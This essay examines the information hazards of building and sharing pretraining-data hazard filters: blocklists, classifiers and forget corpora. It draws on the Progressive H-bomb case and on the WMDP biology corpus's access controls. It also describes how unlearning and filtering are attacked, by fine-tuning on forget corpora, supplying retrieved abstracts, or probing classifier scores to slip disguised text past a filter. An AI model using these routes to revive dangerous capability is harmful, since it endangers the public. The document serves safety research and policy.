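# Information hazards in building and sharing datasets and classifiers that detect dangerous text

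## What a hazard filter is made of, and how its parts can cause harm

A hazard filter is a procedure for finding and removing dangerous documents from the text that developers use to train a language model. These documents could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or break into computer systems. Developers apply the filter to the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web. To build the filter, developers have to collect examples of dangerous text, describe what makes it dangerous and write software that recognises more of it. The examples, descriptions and software could also help someone who wants the dangerous text, so developers have to decide which of them to publish, which to share with a few people and which to keep private.

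### Why developers filter

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, and developers have found that knowledge hard to remove later. They usually try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviewed these methods and reported that, when outside teams attacked them, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on chosen texts. If the dangerous text was never in the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of reviving knowledge it once had.

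The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen questions and answers and close suspicious accounts. A person who has downloaded the weights can switch off any screen that came with them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore ranks filtering among the most durable defences now available. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over twenty times as much medical text as one trained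 with filtering alone.

Companies already filter the training data of models they release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The measures weakened the skill but left much of it in place, and the model still beat its predecessor.

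A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if a person pastes in a textbook chapter or the model finds one through a search tool. Casper and colleagues also cite mixed results from filtering: two studies in which it sharply reduced knowledge of dangerous biology, and a third that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### How a filter runs

Building a hazard filter starts with a written definition of what counts as dangerous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, calls its definition a constitution. The definition has to separate dangerous text from acceptable text in subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same paragraph may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

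Developers then need labelled examples, which are texts marked as dangerous or harmless by experts or another language model. Many of the dangerous examples come from a forget corpus, a collection of texts representing the knowledge the model should lack. Where no labelled texts exist, developers may have a language model write them, as Chen and colleagues did to test their classifiers.

Developers derive two tools from the examples. The first is a blocklist, a list of terms or addresses that mark a document for removal or a closer look. Searching for words takes little computing, so a blocklist can quickly clear most of a huge collection without further checks. It also catches many harmless documents, because a newspaper report on an epidemic shares much of its vocabulary with a laboratory manual. The second tool is a hazard classifier, a model trained on the labelled examples that scores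 each text by how likely it is to contain dangerous content. In the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), documents flagged by the blocklist go on to the classifier. This arrangement kept the computing used for filtering below one per cent of that used for training.

Finally, the developers choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, so Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds to see how much useful ability was lost at each. Developers may replace the removed documents with others to keep the training set the same size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents, and lost less harmless knowledge for the same reduction in the targeted knowledge. They used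 medical text as proxy data, meaning real text about a less dangerous subject that stands in for the dangerous text.

After the model goes on to pretraining, the developers still have the written definition, the labelled corpus, the blocklist, the classifier's weights, the threshold and a record of the removed documents.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" and defined it as a risk that arises from the spread or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A blocklist that has never left a company's server is still an information hazard under this definition, because an employee could leak it or an intruder could copy it.

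Bostrom classified information hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable team to work out the rest.

An attention hazard arises when someone points out which facts matter, even if all of them are public. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm faces an enormous number of possible methods and does not know which are worth pursuing. If defenders spend all their effort discussing viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a promising method. He also describes a template hazard, in which the risk comes from providing something to imitate. His examples are a bad role model and a firm's working processes, which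 a competitor can observe and copy.

A hazard filter can involve all of these. Most public discussion of dangerous text concerns data hazards, yet nearly everything in a filter's training set may already be on the open web. A developer who asks only whether a document is secret will therefore conclude that there is nothing to protect, and will overlook what the filter's builders added by sorting the documents.

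### Who might want the parts

The labelled corpus is the most obviously useful part. Other developers want it to train their own filters, and researchers want it to test unlearning. An attacker could want it for fine-tuning, to restore what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a lack of computing power will hardly stop such an attacker, since anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands, and that the main obstacle may be finding good training text. They estimate that collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert work. If they are right, a filter protects a model partly because attackers lack a collection like the one its builders assembled. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a lack of data would delay attackers for long. Nobody has measured how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the damage it can do,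 so the argument for guarding it rests on a plausible guess.

The record of removed documents resembles the corpus but is larger and rougher. It may hold the texts or only their addresses. Either way, it picks out the worrying pages from a large part of the web. This creates an aggregation hazard, which is the added risk when people collect, sort and label items that are harmless or obscure on their own. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) notes this change in exposure for secrets gathered into an open training set. Website owners and scientists have a legitimate reason to want the record, because it would show them whether a filter had removed their work.

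A blocklist is short and easy to copy. It may contain nothing new to a specialist, but a novice could learn from it which terms specialists treat as signs of dangerous text, and so what to search for. Smaller developers want a blocklist because it is the only component that runs on almost any computer. It may also be the easiest component to do without. Chen and colleagues added a list of names connected with CBRN weapons to their trained classifier and saw no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that the list would have flagged.

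A developer who has the classifier's weights can start filtering immediately, without handling the dangerous examples. But someone could also use the classifier's scores to find dangerous text, or to check whether a disguised text would get past the filter. The threshold is a single number that reveals little alone, but auditors and evaders both want it because, together with the weights, it determines exactly which texts pass.

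The written definition usually contains the least technical detail, although a precise one has to name the topics and steps that worry its writers most. Critics and regulators want to read it because it determines what a model may learn. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that governments can use AI safety methods for censorship, and they point to Chinese AI companies that use keyword lists to filter politically unwelcome material from training data. A censor can copy the filtering procedure and replace the laboratory terms with other words. This is a template hazard, and keeping the original list secret does not prevent it because the censor doesn't need that list.

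### Measuring a filter, and the risk of sharing it

Three measures describe how well a filter sorts. Recall is the share of dangerous items that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact dangerous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. With *TP* for dangerous documents flagged, *FN* for dangerous documents missed, *FP* for harmless documents flagged and *TN* for harmless documents passed:

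| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall | *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) |
| Precision | *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) |
| False positive rate | *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*) |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but when dangerous text is rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. In an invented collection of one million documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous, a filter with 90 per cent recall catches 900 of the dangerous ones. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Its precision is then 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 per cent, so about eleven of every twelve documents it removes are harmless. The developer may accept this because the filter removes only 1 per cent of the harmless documents.

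Even a crude filter saves most of the searching for someone who obtains the documents it removes. About one in twelve of the removed documents is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand in the full collection, so dangerous documents are some eighty times as common. A more precise filter removes less harmless text, but this also makes the removed documents more hazardous to keep.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already find or build. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates the idea with early studies of chatbots from 2023. People with only an internet connection obtained information related to biological weapons at similar rates to people who also had an AI model, so by this measure the chatbots added little risk.

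Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves up with every release can hide a steady rise in total danger, since each step looks small. If a filter's corpus contains only public documents, comparing contents alone would put the marginal risk of releasing the corpus at zero. A fair comparison would account for the time and expertise a person would need to find and sort those documents unaided.

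### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

One argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse that decision, and the same is true of releasing a word list or a folder of documents. A developer who is unsure how much the material could help someone make a mass-casualty weapon therefore has good reason to wait. Few people need the most sensitive parts for honest work, so withholding them may do little harm.

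Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom observes that a clumsy attempt to hide something draws attention to its value. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

People who favour openness first point out that filters make errors, because web text comes in many languages, harm often depends on context, and moderation systems have biases. A filter may remove useful medical text, or miss dangerous text in a language its makers cannot read. Outsiders can find such errors only if they can examine the filter's parts, and often they cannot. Developers differ widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Casper and colleagues note that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developers filtered and how much computing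 power they used to do it. This makes it hard to explain why filtering worked in some models and failed in gpt-oss.

Cost is another reason to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. Withholding a filter to prevent misuse could therefore increase misuse, because a small developer who cannot get an existing filter may well release a model without one, and anyone can then download a model with the dangerous knowledge intact.

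Secrecy also gives power to the owners of a list of forbidden text, because they can add whatever they like. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that people inside a secret system come to value access for the status it gives them. Kantrowitz also believed that openness would serve a country better, even in purely military terms. Bostrom leaves the general question of openness versus secrecy unsettled.

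Much of the disagreement shrinks when people consider the filter's parts separately. Casper and colleagues ask for openness about research, methods and evaluations, and a developer can describe a method in full without releasing the texts behind it. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, released their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed. Gated access is a middle option between publication and secrecy, in which material is released only to people who apply, identify themselves and accept conditions. The hard choices concern parts that outsiders need in order to check the work but that an attacker could use unmodified, above all the labelled corpus and the classifier's weights.

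Few developers have faced these choices for long, so there is little evidence from AI alone. Other fields, including nuclear secrecy, internet blocking, the policing of abuse images and the sale of made-to-order DNA, have kept lists of dangerous things for decades. The ten cases below come from these fields and from AI, and in each one people had to describe or collect dangerous material to guard against it. Each case study covers what they withheld, from whom, the drawbacks of withholding it, and the result. The result is usually the hardest to determine, because a prevented attack seldom leaves evidence, though a leak can.

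## Public facts that become dangerous together: US secrecy law and the Progressive case

American officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether facts that are harmless one by one can become secret when someone puts them together. A single shipping record from a weapons plant shows almost nothing, but enough of them show how much the plant produces. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial that information that seems insignificant may well become significant beside other information. The disputes begin when a government uses the theory to justify withholding something. A labelled corpus creates the same aggregation hazard, and the people who argued over the theory had to work out what a compiler adds to facts that anyone could already find.

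### The rule on compilations

Presidents set most American secrecy rules by executive order. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal an additional association or relationship, and if that association meets two conditions:

1. It meets the order's ordinary standards for classification. Among other things, an official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.
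2. The individual items do not already reveal it.

A large collection therefore does not qualify merely because of its size. The order still appears to be in force. In September 2026 Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, wrote that executive order governs classification almost exclusively, and linked to the government's page for this order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

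The Federation of American Scientists found the same wording on compilations in the order that preceded Obama's. It also reported that in July 2008 the US Navy told the people who classify its information to consider compilations because its networks held so much data. The Federation warned that the practice is open to misuse because it requires even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a later proposal to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which would keep records from the public without classifying them.

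### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to suppress a compilation came under the Atomic Energy Act. The act covers "all data" on the design of nuclear weapons, including data the government doesn't own, so it also limits what an AI company may assemble by itself.

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all of it came from unclassified sources. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. According to Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), an editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government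 sued on 8 March.

Warren stopped publication temporarily the next day. On 26 March he offered both sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and people from the media. When the two sides did not agree to this, he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against an American publication.

The government claimed that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Warren did not have to accept that claim, because he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had said much the same under oath. The ruling therefore gives weaker support for restricting compilations of purely public information than the government's argument suggests.

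Warren did, however, explain what a compiler contributes. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, Morland had needed enough expertise to recognize relevant information, and had to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He compared Morland's work with that of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few of its readers could have done.

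He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. As an example of such a delay, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an apparently elementary idea about chain reactions, and that nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

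Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but that people can later repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. He called this difference a "disparity of risk". The argument is strong when the harm is likely, but it compares only the worst outcomes and gives little weight to their probability. If judges applied it to every subject that could conceivably contribute to mass death, they would nearly always favour secrecy.

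He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. This part of his reasoning does not apply well to a hazard filter, because outsiders need to see the papers to know whether the filter removes useful medical ones.

The injunction did not last. Richard Parker writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia, that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter and several more threatened to. The government gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive*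 ran Morland's article in November 1979. It is hard to know whether the article helped any country, since a country that used it in a weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose that.

The attempt to suppress Morland's account produced public evidence of its accuracy. Warren wrote in his published findings that public sources suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the American one, and that Morland's account was more accurate than any earlier publication. A foreign scientist unsure which version to believe could now find the answer in a court record. The Argonne letter posed a related risk, an attention hazard, because it directed readers to the published sources that mattered.

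### The case against classifying compilations

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge K-25 nuclear site, argued against classifying compilations of unclassified information. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials, gathered from many sources into one document. Quist reasoned that if every item is unclassified, an adversary can obtain them all and make the same compilation, so classifying it costs money without protecting anything. He added that it also weakens respect for the rules that guard real secrets.

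Quist relied on what classification officials call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. He compared a secret to a photograph cut into a jigsaw puzzle. Officials must withhold at least one key piece so that nobody can assemble the whole picture from the rest. If public pieces do add up to a secret, somebody mistakenly released the key piece earlier, and the remedy is to classify it.

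He also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument is less convincing because it assumes, contrary to the mosaic theory, that the total damage is just the sum of the damage from each item.

Quist's rule applies only where the compiler has added nothing of substance. Clerks can put a city's residents in alphabetical order or make a table of road distances without understanding the subject. The rule doesn't cover technical handbooks, for which experts choose the reliable data from a larger body, or review articles, for which experts evaluate the work covered. Quist accepted that officials may classify such a work if the added judgement is itself secret or reveals a secret when combined with the public facts. He treated associations separately. An ordinary material, for example, can become sensitive once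 someone links it to a secret project.

He rejected an exception for compilations that merely took a lot of work. He thought effort counted only when it required scientific or technical expertise. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* mentions a guideline of 15 person-years for such effort, which officials used during the Manhattan Project when they considered declassifying information.

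The later version also shows how hard it is to draw a line by quantity. In one hypothetical case, the location of a single American missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret, and nobody can say whether a list of 23 or 499 should be secret too. Judges have struggled with the same problem. In 1982 a reporter sought readiness ratings for the Army's 168 major combat units, although a single unit's rating was unclassified under an Army regulation. The trial court ordered their release, noting that different people could each ask for one rating. The appeals court reversed, relying largely on the Army's account of what it had always considered secret.

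### Claims that nobody can test

That deference worried David Pozen, then a law student at Yale. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) examined how agencies used the theory to refuse requests for government records. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid", but found that agencies applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong. An agency only has to suggest that an unknown adversary might combine a record with other information, and the requester cannot show that no such adversary exists.

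In an interview for WNYC's *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen added that the theory has no natural limit, because almost any fact might be dangerous beside some other fact. In his worst example, the government used the theory to close a whole class of deportation hearings without considering what each hearing might reveal. By 2005 agencies had lost only one public-records case in which they invoked it. In that case, a reporter had asked for statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants whose targets learn of them only later. The court made its own assessment of the supposed danger and found it too weak to justify secrecy.

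The FBI once tried to test the theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), Judge Williams recalled a 1982 article by then FBI director William Webster about a test called "Operation Mosaic". The plaintiff had requested records of the FBI's thinking on the theory, and the court held that the Bureau had not adequately explained how it handled the request.

### A labelled corpus of published papers

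Executive Order 13526 would not cover most corpora that AI developers assemble, such as the WMDP biology corpus, which its makers drew from public papers. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security. The order's second condition is still a useful test for a developer. Collecting every paper that mentions a certain family of viruses reveals nothing beyond what is in the papers, but labeling one of them as useful for a weapon can reveal something that is not apparent from the paper itself.

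Quist's reasoning would allow a developer to publish the folder. His usual remedy, keeping the key piece secret, would not work here because nobody can recall a published paper. He and Warren largely agree about the other consideration, the value that the compiler added, which both attributed to expert judgement. How much this judgement is worth depends on the adversary. Quist told people classifying documents to assume a highly qualified reader who knew everything already released, which made sense when the adversary was a rival state. Such a reader would gain little from a corpus of public papers, but a novice or a small group could gain much more.

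Pozen's criticism applies to developers too. A company that withholds a corpus of public papers is making a mosaic claim, usually without a judge to examine it. The claim may be right, but outsiders have little reason to accept it unless the company can say what its work added to the papers.

Compiling public facts adds selection from a huge literature, expert confirmation that an item matters, and a form that computers can process. The form is the easiest of these to reproduce, since converting papers into clean text is clerical work that software mostly does. It still matters, because someone can train a model on such a file without reading or understanding it.

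Picking out the relevant papers used to take a lot of labor, and language models have greatly reduced it. Suppose the papers are scattered among a million abstracts. A person who spends one minute on each needs about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years, which is over half of the Manhattan Project guideline. At 300 tokens each, the abstracts total 300 million tokens, which a language model could read for 30 dollars at an assumed price of ten cents per million. Someone with an open-weight model could do this without a company monitoring them. But at the error rates in the earlier filter example, the first pass would flag nearly 11,000 abstracts, most of them harmless. Checking them at ten minutes each would take a person about 1,800 hours, though a second pass by a better model could shorten that.

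Expert confirmation is harder to copy. A model can rate every paper, but a novice cannot easily check the ratings, just as a reader in 1979 could find several proposed bomb designs without knowing which was right. This obstacle shrinks as models' judgement approaches that of specialists, and a state laboratory with its own experts never faced it. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker would need both money and expert work to build a corpus. Cheaper sorting probably reduces the money needed more than the expert work.

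A developer should therefore be most careful with the experts' judgements. Deleting the labels is not always enough, because if experts chose every paper in a corpus, a paper's presence there shows that it matters. A broad collection that a non-expert could have made with a keyword search carries much less of this risk, but it is also less useful for training a filter.

Developers can test their mosaic claims more easily than a government can, because they have the finished corpus to compare against. They could give a team of non-specialists a fixed budget, a search engine and a current language model, ask them to rebuild the corpus from public sources, and measure how many of the experts' choices they recover. Withholding the original would protect little if the team recovered most of those choices in a week, but if it recovered few, the developer would have better evidence for secrecy than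 agencies usually gave the courts. The team's attempt would itself be a hazardous collection, and the developer would have to repeat the test as models improved.

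## The WMDP biology corpus: handing out sensitive text on request

The 2024 public release of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark left out its widely used biology forget corpus. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions test whether a language model knows things close to what a weapon-maker would need. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, organised the project with the data company Scale AI and more than twenty universities, consultants and companies. People could get the corpus by filling in a form run by one of these partners, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The papers in the corpus came from a public index, so the form restricted access to the selection of papers but not to the information in them.

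### Questions close to the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of dangerous knowledge because AI companies kept their own tests private, which limited outside research on measuring and removing such knowledge. A public test of actual weapons knowledge would have helped attackers, so the team tested proxies, meaning knowledge that leads to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For instance, a cyberweapon has several components, so a model without knowledge of the components will have difficulty helping with the whole weapon.

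Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The current set has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team also asked experts to flag any question they considered sensitive, and dropped every flagged question. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess publication under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on sending military and dual-use technology abroad. These rules matter here because a file on a public website can be downloaded abroad. A legal review of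 this kind does not establish how much publication would help an attacker.

During this process the team removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private test. It tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the private and public questions before and after unlearning. Both times, the model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. Li and colleagues concluded that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge. The result is also a reason for caution about the corpus, because if unlearning these papers removes knowledge that reviewers thought too sensitive to publish, training a model on them might supply some of it.

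The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. In April 2024, after feedback from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the team also removed some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. It dropped some overlong cybersecurity questions too. Outsiders could point out such mistakes because the questions were public.

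### How the team collected the corpora

The biology forget corpus consists of 24,453 papers from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. Li and colleagues describe them as papers used to generate the biology questions. There are about 19 papers per question, so experts probably didn't assess each one carefully, and a paper's presence is a weaker sign of danger than an expert's label would be. Still, the corpus narrows PubMed's tens of millions of papers to a collection that one person can download and train a model on.

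The cybersecurity corpus took less expert work. The team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for a list of terms, then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for usable technical detail on attacks, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The paper prints the search terms and the instructions to the model, so restricting access to this corpus would have achieved little. The team did not try unlearning in chemistry because it was unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities.

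The project therefore treated its materials in different ways:

| Material | Size | Access in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 3,668 questions | Open download |
| Cybersecurity forget corpus | About 1,000 passages | Open download |
| Biology forget corpus | 24,453 papers | Request form |
| Removed biology questions | 122 questions | Private |

### The request form

SecureBio's form asks for the applicant's name, email address and institutional affiliations, or "N/A" if they have none. Applicants also have to list every collaborator who wants or may get access, with their affiliations. Academics have to include their principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for the work. By applying, applicants agree not to distribute the dataset beyond that list without explicit permission.

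SecureBio created the form and supplied the contact address, so it presumably handled the requests. The form's opening page doesn't identify who decides on requests or list any grounds for refusal. It directs applicants to write in if the corpus has not arrived within 24 hours. That leaves little time to check more than an applicant's university web page, which suggests that SecureBio expected to approve most requests.

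The promise covers the dataset itself and, on its face, leaves recipients free to publish material derived from the papers, such as a list of terms or a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter for *Deep Ignorance* partly from this corpus. A team that wants to control derived material too would have to say so in its conditions.

### The move to Hugging Face

CAIS has since listed the corpus on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has copies of the project's instructions from before and after the change. In a copy from October 2024, people had to use the form to get the biology corpus, but they could download the other corpora directly with a password printed beside the link. Anyone reading the page could use the password, though it may keep automated crawlers from copying the text into training data. A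 later copy links to Hugging Face for both forget corpora and no longer includes the form.

CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face lists about 24,500 rows for the biology corpus, which matches the original number of papers. CAIS last updated the corpus on 29 May 2025. In June 2026 the page showed 565 downloads, which may include repeat downloads by the same person.

The listing does not show whether CAIS approves requests by hand, lets the website approve them automatically or has no gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, a dataset is open unless its owner turns on access requests. By default, the website then admits anyone who shares a username and email address. The owner can instead choose to approve each person manually, and can add questions, such as what the data will be used for.

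With automatic approval, the owner gets a list of names but nobody assesses the applicants. Manual approval lets the owner refuse applicants. Under either setting, the owner can later withdraw a person's access, which prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies already downloaded. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so each collaborator has to apply separately, whereas a single applicant could name a whole team on SecureBio's form.

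### Undoing unlearning and filtering with the same text

A forget corpus is ordinary text on an unwanted subject, and its effect on a model depends on the training procedure. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues developed, called RMU, uses it to disrupt knowledge. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and RMU's loss has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

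The forget loss falls as the model's activations on the forget corpus approach a large random pattern, which later parts of the model can't use. The retain loss falls as its activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia approach those of the original model. The number *α* sets the weight of the retain loss.

On Yi-34B, an open-weight model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6 to 70.6. The model lost much more harmless knowledge in subjects close to the targeted material, with accuracy on ordinary virology questions dropping from 57.2 to 22.3 per cent, slightly below guessing.

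Ordinary fine-tuning on a forget corpus has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget corpus, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers and acknowledged that it did not solve this problem for open-weight models. An attacker may not need the corpus, because training on loosely related public text, such as medical articles, can also restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed.

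A filtered model is harder to attack because it has no suppressed knowledge to revive. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on the biology corpus. The attack made two passes through the corpus, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Each step used 16 passages of at most 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps could cover at most 328 million tokens. The 305 million tokens must therefore include both passes, which means the corpus has roughly 150 million tokens, or about 6,200 per paper.

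The text suited the attack because the test questions came from the same literature, but fine-tuning on it did not undo the filtering. Before the attack, the filtered models performed at chance on a fill-in version of the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models resisted the attack substantially throughout its 10,000 steps, and that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. However, their unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the public multiple-choice questions, so the experiment measures how well filtering keeps a model from relearning fairly modest knowledge. A larger model might learn more from the same papers.

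An attacker can also retrieve text from the corpus and supply it to a model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the corpus, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up, largely prevented this. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

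These results suggest that keeping this particular corpus from attackers has limited value. Attackers can undo unlearning without it, and fine-tuning on it alone did not defeat the filter. It probably helps them mainly by saving time they would spend searching for papers to paste into a model or to start a larger and more dangerous collection.

### What a corpus costs to make

O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers will run short of good training text before they run short of computing power. As evidence, they cite the WMDP project, which they say spent over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations.

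The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing the questions, about $55 each. The biology corpus was partly a by-product of that work, and the figure doesn't separate the cost of finding papers from the cost of writing and checking questions. A rough collection can cost little to build. For the cybersecurity corpus, the team needed only search terms, a script and an existing open-weight model.

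The expertise needed to collect such data is a better reason to expect it to be scarce. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* requested funding for the project to pay consultants and contractors for this work. It listed as a main risk that they might produce general biology or chemistry data, which would be useless for unlearning, instead of data on precursors to dangerous abilities. An attacker who hires help would face the same difficulty, and would also have to hide the purpose from the people hired.

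O'Brien and colleagues add that the WMDP corpus is a fairly harmless proxy, and that a truly hazardous collection could be much harder to build. That seems right, but it means the protection comes mostly from the absence of a worse corpus, and restricting access to this one does little to prevent a worse one. Once someone built a worse one, it would be easy to copy, so it would stay scarce only while everyone who had it kept it private.

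### The chance of a leak

Suppose that each of *n* recipients leaks the corpus with probability *p*, independently of the others. One recipient keeps it private with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 200 recipients and a 0.5 per cent chance for each, the probability that everyone keeps the corpus private is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37 per cent. That leaves a 63 per cent chance of a leak, although each recipient is 99.5 per cent reliable. Other assumptions give these results:

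| Recipients | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good data on how often researchers leak gated datasets. But the formula shows how quickly the total risk grows as an owner admits more people. At *p* = 0.5 per cent, an owner who wants to keep the total risk below 10 per cent can admit 21 people. To admit 200 at the same total risk, the owner would need recipients who are about a tenth as likely to leak the dataset.

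The chance of a leak depends on how many people hold a copy, which can be far higher than the number of approved forms. If each of 200 applicants lists three collaborators, 800 people have the corpus and the chance of a leak reaches 98 per cent. Leaks can also be accidental. A student might upload the training data with the code because a journal asks for both, or leave it in a shared folder that later becomes public.

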